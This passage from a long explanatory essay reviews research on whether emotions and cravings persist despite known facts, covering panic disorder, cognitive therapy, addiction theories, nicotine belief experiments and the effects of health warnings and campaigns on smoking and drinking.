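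Questionnaires may also miss part of what therapy changes. According to *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy*, Barber and DeRubeis proposed that therapy might change people's underlying beliefs, only deactivate them for a while, or teach people to answer their gloomy thoughts. Someone who has learned to answer such thoughts may have them as often as before and still feel better.

### Catastrophic beliefs in panic disorder

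The case for belief change is stronger in panic disorder, where the theory involves a specific belief. In 1986 the psychologist David Clark proposed that panic attacks begin when people mistake harmless sensations for signs of disaster. For example, someone notices their heart racing and thinks they are having a heart attack. The thought frightens them, so their heart races faster, which seems to confirm the thought. Learning that the sensation is harmless should break this cycle.

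In 2007 Stefan Hofmann and colleagues compared treatments in 91 people with panic disorder. Changes in panic-related thoughts accounted for improvement in those who had cognitive behavioural therapy, but not in those who took only the antidepressant imipramine. If frightening thoughts faded only because panic did, the drug group should have shown the same pattern. But the researchers measured thoughts and panic only before and after treatment, so they couldn't tell which changed first.

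Teachman, Marker and Clerkin (2010) came closer to establishing which changes first, beliefs or panic. They repeatedly measured 43 patients during 12 weeks of group therapy and found that falls in catastrophic misinterpretation predicted later falls in panic attacks, distress and avoidance. But they did not randomly assign patients to change their beliefs, so something else, such as practice at facing bodily sensations, could have changed beliefs quickly and panic more slowly.

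An older experiment did manipulate a belief directly. In 1989 Sanderson, Rapee and Barlow asked 20 people with panic disorder to breathe air with added carbon dioxide, which causes breathlessness and a pounding heart. They told everyone that when a light came on, they could turn a dial to reduce the gas. The light came on for only half of them, and the dial did nothing. Eight of the ten people who never saw the light had a panic attack, compared with two of the ten who saw it. Both groups breathed the same air, so the difference must come from what they believed. But the belief was about control over the gas, and the experiment lasted minutes, so it shows that a belief can prevent a panic attack, not that therapy cures panic disorder by changing beliefs.

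### Arguing with a belief or testing it

The employee could also test the fear by reporting a small mistake and seeing how the boss reacts. Cognitive therapists call this a behavioural experiment. It works much like the exposure exercises described earlier.

In 2003 James Bennett-Levy asked trainee therapists to compare thought records with behavioural experiments, having practised both on themselves. They reported more change from the behavioural experiments, though this may reflect what they expected. In 2012 McManus, Van Doorn and Yiend randomly assigned volunteers to one technique or the other. Both weakened a belief about the danger of not washing one's hands, with a slight advantage for the behavioural experiment.

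Even a clear advantage would have two possible explanations. Acting on a belief may change emotions that reasoning can't, or it may just provide better evidence. Seeing a boss shrug off an actual mistake is more convincing than listing reasons to expect that reaction. To separate these explanations, researchers could show a third group a recording of someone else's experiment, which would give them similar evidence without the experience.

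### "I know it, but I do not feel it"

Therapists often hear clients say that a thought still feels true even though they know it is false. Sometimes the client may not believe the alternative. *Understanding Client Difficulties in Transdiagnostic Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behaviour Therapy* analysed 90 reports of trouble with thought challenging. In 38 of them, people could identify the unhelpful thought but had trouble finding an alternative, believing it or acting on it. Someone who writes down a reassuring sentence only to complete the form has not accepted it as fact, so their fear does not conflict with what they believe.

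For people who do believe it, the psychologists John Teasdale and Philip Barnard proposed an explanation in *Affect, Cognition and Change* (1993) that distinguishes two levels of meaning. Propositional meaning is what a sentence states, such as "my boss will not fire me", and it can be true or false. Implicational meaning is a general sense of how things stand, such as being in danger or being a failure. It draws on many thoughts, as well as tone of voice, posture and bodily sensations, and cannot be fully expressed in a single sentence. In their theory, only implicational meaning produces emotion directly. A thought record can therefore correct the employee's belief about being fired while a tight stomach and memories of the last boss maintain the sense of danger.

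Teasdale and colleagues tested part of the theory in 1995 by asking people to complete sentences such as "Always seeking the approval of other people is the road to...". Depressed people should choose words like "success" if depression changes their general outlook so that their worth seems to depend on approval, but words like "misery" if it only brings gloomy words to mind. Depressed patients gave more positive endings than other people, and gave fewer as they recovered. This suggests that depression involves more than having negative thoughts. It doesn't show that the outlook causes the mood, or that the mind stores meaning at two separate levels.

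Berwian and colleagues explain the lingering fear more simply, as the result of a cached value that new beliefs don't change. They add that people rely more on cached values under stress, so the old fear may return just when the employee has to speak to the boss. Unlike implicational meaning, a cached value has no content, so changing the employee's posture should affect it only by changing what happens next. But both theories support using new experience or vivid imagination, so the success of either method would not show which theory was right.

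The employee's belief may also weaken outside the boss's door, as Jane's might when Fido comes close. A therapist could check by asking the employee to rate the chance of being fired while standing there. If the employee still says 5 per cent and is still terrified, weak belief probably doesn't explain the fear.

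## Craving that persists despite known harm

Someone can know exactly what a drug is doing to them and still crave it, just as the employee who puts the chance of being fired at 5 per cent is still terrified. The three survivors in Buenos Aires seem to have had this kind of craving. According to one influential theory, repeated drug use can make craving grow even when the drug gives no more pleasure than before. If that is right, people could learn that a drug is ruining their health, and even that they no longer enjoy it much, without craving it less.

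### How "wanting" outgrows "liking"

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review their 1993 theory that intermittent drug use starts a process they call incentive sensitisation. (This is Terry Robinson, not the Robinson who worked with Berridge on the salty lever.) People often become tolerant to a drug, so the same dose has less effect. But some effects grow with repetition, especially when doses come in bursts with gaps between them. For example, rats become increasingly active with repeated doses of amphetamine.

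Intermittent drug use also changes the dopamine system in susceptible animals and people. The drug releases more dopamine than it used to, and the system overreacts when a person encounters a drug cue or vividly imagines taking the drug, though it isn't overactive all the time. Stress makes the reaction stronger. These changes can last for months or years after the last dose.

On this theory, dopamine produces "wanting", the pull of a cue, but not "liking", the pleasure a reward gives when consumed. A sensitised person therefore feels a growing pull towards the drug while their enjoyment of it stays the same or declines. In the salty-lever equation, sensitisation would act like a lasting rise in κ, the bodily factor that strengthens a cue's pull. If κ rose to 7.4, a cue with a learned value of 1 would have a pull of 3. Neither the learned value nor κ depends on whether the person believes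 the drug is harmful.

The first evidence that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure came from rats' facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. When researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in rats' striatum, the rats no longer ate or drank on their own, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar solution was put in their mouths. In other rats, stimulating the dopamine system increased the pursuit of food but not signs of pleasure.

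Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, provides similar evidence. Some patients become apathetic about food and other rewards, yet they rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do. But up to 45 per cent of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop strong new urges, sometimes to gamble, shop or binge on food. Some patients also crave far more of another dopamine medicine, L-dopa, than their doctors prescribe, although they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

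A ten-year study of drinkers found the pattern that Robinson and Berridge's theory predicts in ordinary addiction. Those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. Robinson and Berridge stress that their theory requires only that desire grow out of proportion to pleasure, not that pleasure fade. The drinkers could still have given their enjoyment as a reason to drink, so their desire still had some connection with pleasure.

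### Working for a drug that seems worthless

Some drug users continue to seek a drug even when they can't detect any effect from it. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to change their heart rate or give them noticeable pleasure. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

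If the buttons seemed identical, preferring one took the users no effort, so a very slight pull could have decided their choice. Lamb, Preston and colleagues set a harder test in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*. Their five volunteers, all of whom had injected heroin in the past, had to press a lever 100 times to produce a brief flash of light, which was only a step towards an injection. They worked for a low dose of morphine that they said had no effect, but not for a placebo.

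Robinson and Berridge interpret both results as "wanting" without conscious desire or pleasure. The results also fit a simpler account, in which the drug strengthened the action that preceded it, as Thorndike thought rewards did in general. On either account, the users' beliefs about what they were getting did not fully control what they did. But they were not resisting a drug they thought harmful, so the experiments provide little evidence about craving despite known harm.

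### Rats that return to a shock

Robinson and Berridge's theory implies that an animal could want something it doesn't like at all. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) tested this with a metal rod that shocked rats whenever they touched it. The researchers had made certain neurons in the rats' amygdala sensitive to light. A laser switched these neurons on whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod.

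Untreated rats touched the shock rod about three times on the first day and had almost stopped by the third. Rats whose neurons responded to the laser averaged about 14 shocks a day, roughly eight times as many as the untreated rats. They also climbed over a shoebox-sized barrier to reach the rod, about ten or twelve times in 20 minutes.

Nguyen and Berridge tested whether the laser itself felt good enough to be worth a shock by letting the rats switch it on without one. About 40 per cent of the rats didn't switch it on, even though they too had been strongly attracted to the rod. The laser seems to have made the rod attractive without being much of a reward in itself. It may also have dulled the rats' fear, since they spent only about a tenth as long as untreated rats kicking bedding at the rod, a defensive behaviour.

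These rats knew about the shocks from direct experience, so their behaviour closely parallels addiction. But their attraction to the rod largely depended on their brain activity at the time. When the researchers turned off the laser on the fourth day, contact with the rod fell to between 15 and 22 per cent of its earlier level. It rose again when the laser came back on. A person who relapses after a year without drugs has no such stimulation, so the theory can explain the relapse only if sensitisation has the same effect for much longer.

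### How well craving predicts drug use

Craving can explain addiction only if it affects what people do. Robinson and Berridge cite a meta-analysis of 237 studies, with 51,788 participants, that measured how well drug cues and craving predicted later drug use or relapse. The overall odds ratio was 2.05, meaning that the odds of use or relapse roughly doubled with each additional unit of craving or response to cues. For example, if someone with a given level of craving had a 50 per cent chance of using the drug, someone one unit higher would have a 67 per cent chance.

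The link between craving and drug use was stronger for use on the same day (odds ratio 2.37) than for use more than six months later (1.73). A correction for missing studies reduced the overall odds ratio to 1.31, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of use to only 57 per cent. Even the uncorrected result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, so craving accounts for around 4 per cent of the differences in who uses the drug. *Psychological factors predicting patients' risk of relapse*, a review of 45 studies of people in drug treatment, found only "an indication" that craving might predict relapse to some drugs.

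People who crave more may also differ in other ways, such as how severe their addiction is. Thirty-four studies in the meta-analysis addressed this problem by comparing drug use after drug cues with drug use after neutral ones. Use was higher after drug cues, with an odds ratio of 2.28, which suggests that cues influence behaviour. However, many people who crave a drug don't take it, and some relapse without noticing any craving.

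### Withdrawal, habit and weakened control

For much of the twentieth century, the standard explanation of addiction was that people keep taking drugs to avoid withdrawal. In the best-known version, each dose sets off a pleasant process and then an unpleasant one that restores the balance. The unpleasant process grows with repeated use, until people take the drug mainly for relief. Their craving would then be a fairly reasonable instrumental desire, because they know from experience that the drug will make them feel better.

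Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for relief, but object that if relief were the main motive, getting people through withdrawal would cure them. Many people relapse months after detoxification, and cocaine is highly addictive although withdrawal from it is fairly mild and short. *Longitudinal changes in reinforcement learning during smoking cessation* gives this objection some support. Smokers had more withdrawal symptoms soon after they stopped, but after 30 days their symptoms were no worse than when they had been smoking. Any relapse after that would need another explanation. However, their craving had also dropped markedly by then. These smokers had all abstained for the whole month, and craving may have changed differently in those who dropped out.

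Habit theories propose that cues come to trigger drug-taking regardless of what the person now thinks of the drug, just as the overtrained rats kept pressing a lever for devalued food. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie described an example from his own life. He was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. Finishing food had triggered his old smoking routine while his attention was elsewhere.

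Guthrie's cigarette was automatic, but nothing suggests that he felt driven to smoke it. Some habit theorists therefore add that addictive habits have a "Must Do!" quality. Robinson and Berridge reply that if this means an intense desire to take the drug, then desire explains the behavior rather than habit. They also point out that people with addictions often have to find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a price in new circumstances every day, which they could not do by following a fixed routine. This is a good argument about how people obtain drugs, but it is less convincing about how they take them, since lighting a cigarette can be routine.

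Another explanation is that drug use, or a difference that existed before it, weakens the brain's control over impulses. In *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, Mármol Contreras, Sanchez Rivas and colleagues (2026) describe a version in which an impulsive system that favours immediate rewards overpowers a slower system for weighing future consequences. They themselves propose that frustration, which normally makes people give up on a goal they can't reach, stops having that effect in some drug users. They acknowledge that no research has directly tested this idea.

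Robinson and Berridge agree that weakened control matters, but argue that there must first be an unusually strong urge that needs controlling. The two ideas are compatible, but they differ in what they imply about knowledge. Weak control can explain why a person with a desire of ordinary strength fails to act on what they know, but only a theory of desire can explain why the craving itself survives that knowledge.

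### Whether the theory applies to heroin

Most of the early evidence for incentive sensitisation came from stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (Robinson and Berridge, 2026) responds to critics who doubt that the theory extends to opioids. In one brain-imaging study, people addicted to heroin received 50 milligrams of it and felt euphoric, but the scans showed no increase in dopamine in the striatum. A later study by the same group repeated the result and also found no dopamine release when people were only expecting heroin.

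Euphoria without dopamine release is consistent with a theory that separates dopamine from pleasure. The lack of a dopamine response to expected heroin is a problem, however, because in this theory drug cues trigger "wanting". Robinson and Berridge reply that the imaging method is insensitive, since dopamine may have to rise fivefold to change the signal by 10 per cent. The participants were also taking methadone and were scanned only 24 hours after their last dose, when tolerance could have hidden any sensitisation. Two studies of people who were not dependent on opioids did find dopamine release after opioids, though neither used heroin.

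In many studies, pictures and other cues for opioids activated reward areas in users' brains and provoked craving. The scans measured blood oxygen, so they can't show that dopamine was responsible. The reply about tolerance is plausible, and animal experiments support it, but it makes the theory harder to refute by studying people who have recently used drugs. Scanning former heroin users after several weeks without opioids would be a fairer test.

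### Craving that follows the chance to smoke

Craving for cigarettes seems to depend on more than the time since the last dose. *If the data contradict the theory, throw out the data* (Frenk and Dar, 2011) cites a study of flight attendants whose craving depended more on how soon the flight would end than on how long they had gone without smoking. It also cites a study of religious Jews who don't smoke on the Sabbath. They reported no craving on Saturday morning, after a night without cigarettes, but strong craving on a working day when they could smoke freely.

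Frenk and Dar use these results to argue that smokers don't crave nicotine as such. Their article is a polemic against the US Surgeon General's account of nicotine addiction, and they have both received consulting fees from Imperial Tobacco. But Robinson and Berridge, who disagree with them about much else, accept the flight result. They think people learn that cigarette cues have no effect in the cabin, because smoking never happens there.

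That explanation relies on the smokers' past experience of flights, but they may instead have been responding to knowing that smoking was forbidden. A laboratory experiment comes closer to separating these two explanations. Smokers saw a lit cigarette that they had no chance, a 50 per cent chance or a 100 per cent chance of being allowed to smoke. The higher the chance, the more they craved it. They had no long history of going without cigarettes in the laboratory, so what they expected on that occasion probably affected their craving.

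Craving can respond quickly to whether a cigarette is available, but availability gives a smoker no reason to think smoking is bad. A flight attendant can want a cigarette as soon as she steps off the plane, even though her knowledge of lung cancer is the same as it was in the air.

### What smokers think is in the cigarette

Beliefs about the drug itself also affect craving. In *Belief about Nicotine Modulates Subjective Craving and Insula Activity in Deprived Smokers*, Gu, Lohrenz and colleagues (2016) tested 24 smokers who had not smoked since midnight and did not want to quit. Each came to the laboratory four times and smoked one cigarette per visit, which contained either a normal amount of nicotine or almost none. The researchers told the smoker, truthfully or not, which kind it was.

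| What the smoker was told | Cigarette with nicotine | Cigarette with almost no nicotine |
|---|---|---|
| It contains nicotine | Craving fell | No effect of belief |
| It contains no nicotine | No significant change | No effect of belief |

The same dose of nicotine relieved craving only when smokers knew they were getting it. *The Influence of Placebo Effect on Craving and Cognitive Performance*, a systematic review, describes other experiments in which both receiving nicotine and merely expecting it reduced the urge to smoke. People who merely believed they had taken caffeine likewise had fewer withdrawal symptoms and were less motivated to drink coffee. The dose people believe they are getting may matter too. *Nicotine-related beliefs induce dose-dependent responses in the human brain* (2024) found that smokers' brain responses varied with how much nicotine they thought they were getting,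 much as they would with a real change in dose.

These findings count against any theory in which beliefs can't affect craving. But telling a smoker that a cigarette contains nicotine persuades her that she has had what she wanted. She still desires nicotine as before, just as telling someone they have eaten enough wouldn't mean they had stopped liking food. Gu's experiment was also small, and it measured craving only once after each cigarette, so it can't show how long the effect of a belief lasts.

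### Payments and recovery without treatment

People with addictions also respond to incentives. In a treatment called contingency management, patients receive vouchers, prizes or money when a urine test shows that they haven't taken the drug. Trials have generally found that more patients abstain while the rewards continue, and that the benefit shrinks afterwards. The response to rewards suggests that at least some patients have some control over whether they take the drug, since a voucher would make no difference if they had none.

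Laboratory studies suggest that a stronger dose of a drug takes a larger reward to compete with it. Heishman, Schuh and Schuster, in *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, let volunteers work for either morphine or money. When the researchers raised the payment to two dollars for each completed set of responses, volunteers worked less for the lowest dose that had previously kept them working, but as hard as before for the highest dose.

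Foltin, Haney and colleagues (2015) report in *Development of translational preclinical models in substance abuse* that people continued to choose cocaine even when the researchers made it more expensive or improved the alternative, a game of chance. Mármol Contreras and colleagues also describe strong evidence that higher prices do little to reduce drug use among people with addictions. Yet in another experiment, people with a history of cocaine abuse chose a placebo over a cocaine capsule when they had to spend the following period relaxing, for which cocaine would be less useful.

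Robinson and Berridge note that many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop without treatment by their thirties or forties. They suggest that many of these people never became strongly sensitised. That may be true, but if researchers infer sensitisation from a failure to stop, recovery can never count against the theory. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure people's responses to drug cues first and then see who stopped.

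Recovery does not show that facts about harm reduced anyone's desire. Someone might stop because of a new job, a child or an arrest, and still crave the drug for years. A voucher for abstaining adds a reward that is certain and comes soon, whereas the damage from a drug may be years away. People can abstain to earn the voucher while wanting the drug as much as ever.

### What "compulsive" means

Researchers who regard addiction as a choice cite this evidence to deny that drug-taking is ever compulsive. They are right if "compulsive" is used in Aristotle's sense. His example of compulsion was a man carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to what happens. A flight attendant who waits ten hours for a cigarette and a patient who stays off cocaine for a voucher both have some control over their drug use.

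Robinson and Berridge propose a weaker sense of compulsion, which they call motivational compulsion. It "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". Threats and rewards can overcome such a desire, and a person may resist it many times, but few people could resist it every time. If someone faces 200 independent urges in a year and has a 99 per cent chance of resisting each one, the chance of resisting them all is only about 13 per cent, so this person will probably relapse despite almost always exercising control.

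Some writers compare such craving to severe hunger, in which food fills a starving person's thoughts and becomes nearly irresistible. The comparison shows that a desire can be overwhelming without removing choice, and that this kind of compulsion is a matter of degree, with no clear point at which a very strong desire becomes compulsive.

In either sense of the word, a person can crave a drug while knowing it is harmful, and some beliefs can still affect the craving. Craving changes with people's beliefs about whether a drug is available and whether they have just had it. Beliefs about harm seem to have less influence, but none of these experiments gave some users new facts about harm and compared their craving with that of users who had not heard them.

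## What health information does to smoking, eating and drinking

Public health researchers have often given some people new facts about harm and compared them with people who did not get those facts. The craving experiments lacked this comparison. Most of the public health studies recorded what people bought, ate or gave up, but very few measured how much they still wanted it.

A warning can fail at several points. A smoker has to notice it, believe it, decide to stop and then carry out the decision.

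### From intention to action

The last of these steps has the best evidence. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments in which a treatment had strengthened people's intentions to change. The treated and untreated groups differed by 0.66 on Cohen's d in their intentions, but by only 0.36 in their later behaviour. A randomly chosen treated person would have a stronger intention than a randomly chosen untreated person about 68 per cent of the time, and a greater change in behaviour about 60 per cent of the time. If the treatment had no effect, both figures would be 50 per cent.

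The analysis included these experiments only because the treatment had clearly changed intentions, so the results don't cover messages that fail to change them. They also don't show how many individuals fail to act on their intentions. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of flu vaccination in Hong Kong, cites an estimate by Sheeran that about 47 per cent of people who intend to do something don't do it.

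Intentions appear to affect behaviour more in surveys than in experiments. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising, across 109 samples. But people who already run every week will also say they intend to run, so the behaviour may explain some of the intention.

*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviews meta-analyses on many kinds of behaviour. People who know more about a risk tend to behave a little more safely, but teaching people about it changes their behaviour less than that link would suggest. The review found the same discrepancy for beliefs. It classes the average effect of programmes aimed at knowledge or beliefs as negligible.

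### Cancer warnings in Whitehorse

Most smokers have heard that cigarettes cause cancer, but far fewer drinkers know that alcohol does. According to *Improving Knowledge that Alcohol Can Cause Cancer is Associated with Consumer Support*, only about a quarter of drinkers in Whitehorse, the capital of Canada's Yukon territory, knew this when first surveyed. A warning there could give most drinkers new information.

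In November 2017 the city's one liquor store, which the government owns, began putting bright yellow labels on nearly all its bottles and cans. Some warned that alcohol can cause cancer, including breast and colon cancer. Others gave the national guidelines for low-risk drinking. After a month the government gave in to pressure from alcohol producers and stopped the labeling. By then about 47,000 containers carried the cancer warning. The following spring the store brought back the guidelines and added labels showing how many standard drinks a container held, but it never used the cancer warning again.

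Hobin, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Alcohol Labels as a Tool to Communicate Cancer Risk to Drinkers*, surveyed 2,049 drinkers in Whitehorse and Yellowknife, which is in the neighbouring territory that kept its old labels. The table shows how the answers had changed two months after the cancer warning ended.

| Change in the share of drinkers who | Whitehorse | Yellowknife |
|---|---|---|
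| Recalled a cancer warning without prompting | +24.2 points | +0.6 points |
| Recalled it when shown a list | +35.7 points | +4.1 points |
| Knew that alcohol can cause cancer | +12.1 points | +11.6 points |

Far more people in Whitehorse had noticed the warning, yet knowledge of the cancer risk rose almost equally in both cities. Hobin and colleagues conclude that the labels increased knowledge, but their adjusted odds ratio of 1.1 had a confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.5, so the labels may have added nothing. People in both cities might have heard about the dispute with the producers. They may also have learned from the survey, since it asked everyone whether drinking can cause breast cancer and about half the participants took it again.

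Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Alcohol Warning Labels on Population Alcohol Consumption*, compared alcohol sales in Whitehorse with sales in the surrounding areas and with the city's own earlier sales. Sales per person were 6.3 per cent lower during the eight-month experiment. Sales of the few products without new labels rose by 6.9 per cent, as one would expect if some customers were avoiding the labels.

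The cause of the fall is unclear. Sales dropped even further, by about 10 per cent, after the store returned to its old warning about drinking in pregnancy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effect of the labels had accumulated, but some other change in Whitehorse could have produced the same pattern. Even if the labels were responsible, the cancer warning was on new stock for only one month of the eight. Since knowledge rose no more in Whitehorse than in Yellowknife, the labels may have worked by reminding people of risks they already knew.

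Randomised experiments have been less encouraging. Clarke, Ferrar and colleagues, in *Impact of health warning labels and calorie labels on selection and purchasing*, found no evidence that health warnings reduced how much alcohol people chose or bought online. Maynard, Langfield and colleagues (2017), in *No Impact of Calorie or Unit Information on Ad Libitum Alcohol Consumption*, let participants, mostly students, drink as much beer as they liked in a taste test. Information about calories and alcohol content made no difference to how much they drank, but few of those who received it could remember it accurately, so they may not have taken it in. In January 2026 Kokole, Neufeld and colleagues, in *Impacts of alcohol health warning labels in a real-world setting*, published the plan for a randomised trial with supermarket customers in Barcelona, which should be a better test than a laboratory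 experiment or a study of a single town.

### How many smokers a campaign persuades

Mass-media campaigns reach many more people than labels in one shop. The Communication Initiative's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns* summarises a 2004 analysis by Snyder and colleagues, who found that American health campaigns changed the behaviour of about 8 per cent of the population in the short term.

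Campaigns backed by penalties, such as fines for not wearing a seat belt, changed the behaviour of 17 per cent of people and accounted for much of this average. Without enforcement, campaigns persuaded 5 per cent to start a healthy behaviour and 3 per cent to stop an unhealthy one. Addictive behaviours were especially hard to stop.

In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched *Tips From Former Smokers*, a television campaign about real people's illnesses from smoking that also pointed viewers to help with quitting. Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation*, followed 9,653 smokers and compared places and times with more or less advertising. At the average level of advertising, the share of smokers who tried to quit in a three-month period was 3.9 percentage points higher than it would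 have been with no campaign.

The researchers estimate that the campaign led to 16.4 million attempts over seven years, but only about one million lasting successes. Their figures imply the following for every 1,000 smokers in three months of advertising:

- 39 more people try to quit.
- About three of them are still not smoking six months later.
- Between two and three are still not smoking a year after that.

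The CDC was evaluating its own campaign and relied on smokers' reports. The link with quit attempts is fairly secure, because Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign*, found it again in a separate national survey. The number of lasting successes is less certain, because the researchers could measure six-month abstinence in only four of the seven years and took the later relapse rate from other studies.

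Even without the campaign, about 325 of every 1,000 smokers would have tried to quit in the same three months. Evidently, a large share of smokers already had reasons to quit and were acting on them, and for most the difficulty came after they had decided to quit.

### Genetic risks and calorie counts

Smokers may think that a general warning doesn't apply to them. A genetic test gives them an estimate of their own risk. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) combined 18 trials in which some participants learned what their genes implied about their risk of conditions such as lung cancer, diabetes or heart disease. Learning this had no significant effect on smoking, diet, exercise or motivation to change.

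For smoking, the odds ratio for quitting was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.35. If 100 in every 1,000 smokers would have quit anyway, about 93 would quit after a genetic result, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 130. Most of the trials were also of low quality. In several, the comparison group also received information about risk, so those trials can show only whether the genetic result adds anything. At one American clinic, for instance, all the smokers had a consultation and saw their carbon monoxide readings, and some also learned their genetic result.

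Calorie labels have a small effect that is much better established. In a Cochrane review, *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025) found that people choosing a 600-calorie meal would choose 11 fewer calories if they saw a label. Over a year of one such meal a day, a person would choose about 4,000 fewer calories, or almost seven meals' worth, provided they didn't make up for it elsewhere. People may also eat 35 fewer calories per meal, but the evidence for this is weaker because most of it comes from short laboratory studies.

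### Price and availability

Changing how much something costs or how easy it is to get usually changes behaviour more than information does. In their review, Albarracín and colleagues found that policies affecting access had the largest average effect of any type they examined. Their most striking example is alcohol taxes, with an odds ratio of 5.92. That ratio doesn't measure how much less people drink after a given tax rise. Counting a tax as a change in access is also debatable, because the researchers class pollution taxes as legal sanctions, a category whose average effect they call negligible.

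Vaccination allows a fairer comparison, because researchers have tried several methods on the same behaviour. Giving people information hardly changed their odds of getting vaccinated (odds ratio 1.04), and correcting misinformation did no better (0.94). Payments for COVID-19 vaccination had an odds ratio of 1.44. Providing transport or opening a site nearby doubled the number of people vaccinated.

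As with vouchers for staying off a drug, though, a tax can change what people do without changing what they want.

Facts can even help people get more of what they want. Zhao and colleagues mention a concern that labels showing the number of standard drinks could lead some drinkers to drink more. Someone who wants to get drunk cheaply could use the label to find the most alcohol for the money.

### The long fall in smoking

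In 1964 a report by the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Government surveys found that about 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965 and under 12 per cent in 2022. This fall looks hard to reconcile with campaigns that persuade two or three smokers in a thousand to quit.

Small effects can add up over decades. If a campaign as effective as *Tips* had run continuously from 1965 to 2022, leading 2.4 of every 1,000 remaining smokers to quit for good every three months, and nothing else had changed, the smoking rate would have fallen from 42 per cent to about 24 per cent. These assumptions are generous, since real campaigns stop and start, audiences tire of them, and some people who quit relapse years later.

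The United States also banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, raised tobacco taxes and restricted smoking in workplaces and restaurants. Nicotine patches and other treatments became available, and smoking became less socially acceptable. Because these changes overlapped, the national figures can't show how much each contributed.

Health information probably helped bring about some of the taxes and bans on smoking. Voters who had never heard that smoking causes cancer would have had less reason to accept them. Similarly, Hobin and colleagues cite research in which people who knew that alcohol can cause cancer were more supportive of stricter controls on it. The 1964 report could therefore have reduced smoking even among people it never persuaded, by changing the prices and rules they faced.

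Smoking also fell because many people never started. A teenager who learns about lung cancer and refuses a first cigarette has no learned craving to overcome, so having fewer smokers doesn't mean that knowing the facts weakened anyone's craving.

### What happened to the desire

Health information changes behaviour about as little when no strong desire opposes it, so its weak results don't prove that learned desires resist facts. Few people have a strong desire to stay unvaccinated, yet telling people about vaccines barely changed how many got one. Snyder and colleagues found that campaigns to prevent people from taking up an unhealthy behaviour changed only 3 per cent of people, the same as campaigns to stop one. Forgetting, inconvenience and doubt can all keep people from acting on a fact, whatever they want.

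People may also accept a fact and reasonably carry on as before. A diner who reads that a pudding has 500 calories and orders it anyway may have decided that the pudding is worth the calories. In that case the label has informed the diner, and the desire is not recalcitrant.

A change in behaviour is just as hard to interpret, because craving can persist after the behaviour changes. About 93 per cent of the extra people who tried to quit because of *Tips* were smoking again within six months. This suggests that many still wanted to smoke, although stress or being around other smokers could also have led them to relapse. Craving often fades in people who do stop, as it did over a month in the abstinent smokers described earlier, so a fact might reduce craving indirectly by persuading someone to stop for long enough.

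Brandt would have said that a label or a television advertisement is a poor test of his theory, because he asked people to think about the facts repeatedly and vividly. Making a message more frightening doesn't seem to be enough. Albarracín and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which messages designed to arouse fear had only a small effect on behaviour (d = 0.14). They report a larger effect (d = 0.45) for laboratory training in which people practise thinking differently about food they crave. This training is closer to Brandt's procedure, but the figure measures how much people ate, not how much they wanted the food.

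Researchers could run a more direct test by asking smokers to rate their craving every week, in places with and without advertisements from a campaign like *Tips*. The ratings would have to come from people who hadn't yet tried to quit, because quitting itself changes craving.

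## Whether persistence depends on a divided mind

A smoker can accept that cigarettes cause cancer and still crave one. The craving seems to come from a part of the mind that can't use that fact. If all desires and emotions that persist despite known contrary facts arise this way, a mind without such divisions wouldn't have them. Human phobias and cravings would then be poor evidence about more unified reasoners, which some researchers expect advanced AIs to become.

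Few writers, if any, defend this whole argument, but its parts have supporters. In 1990 the philosopher Paul Griffiths argued that some emotions are automatic responses that beliefs hardly affect. In iCog's *The cognitive impenetrability of recalcitrant emotions*, Majeed uses this idea to explain why recalcitrant emotions persist. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that self-improving AI systems will come to approximate the ideally rational agents of economics. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, comes closest to the conclusion by warning against reading human motives into machines, though the warning is about motives in general, not recalcitrance. Bostrom adds that an AI's "drives", in Omohundro's sense, would be useful subgoals, not urges that willpower might resist.

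### Comparing fear to a visual illusion

Two lines of equal length look unequal if the arrowheads at their ends point outwards on one and inwards on the other, even to someone who has measured them. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor took such illusions as evidence of informational encapsulation, which means that one mental process can't use information held elsewhere in the mind. He considered encapsulation the main feature of modules, his term for specialised mental systems that work quickly and automatically.

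Jane's fear of Fido looks similar. Some philosophers therefore hold a perceptual theory of emotion, in which fearing Fido is a way of perceiving him as dangerous. The older judgement theory holds that fearing Fido involves judging him dangerous, which implies that Jane contradicts herself, since she also judges him harmless. The perceptual theory avoids this problem because people can see the lines as unequal while judging them equal, without contradiction.

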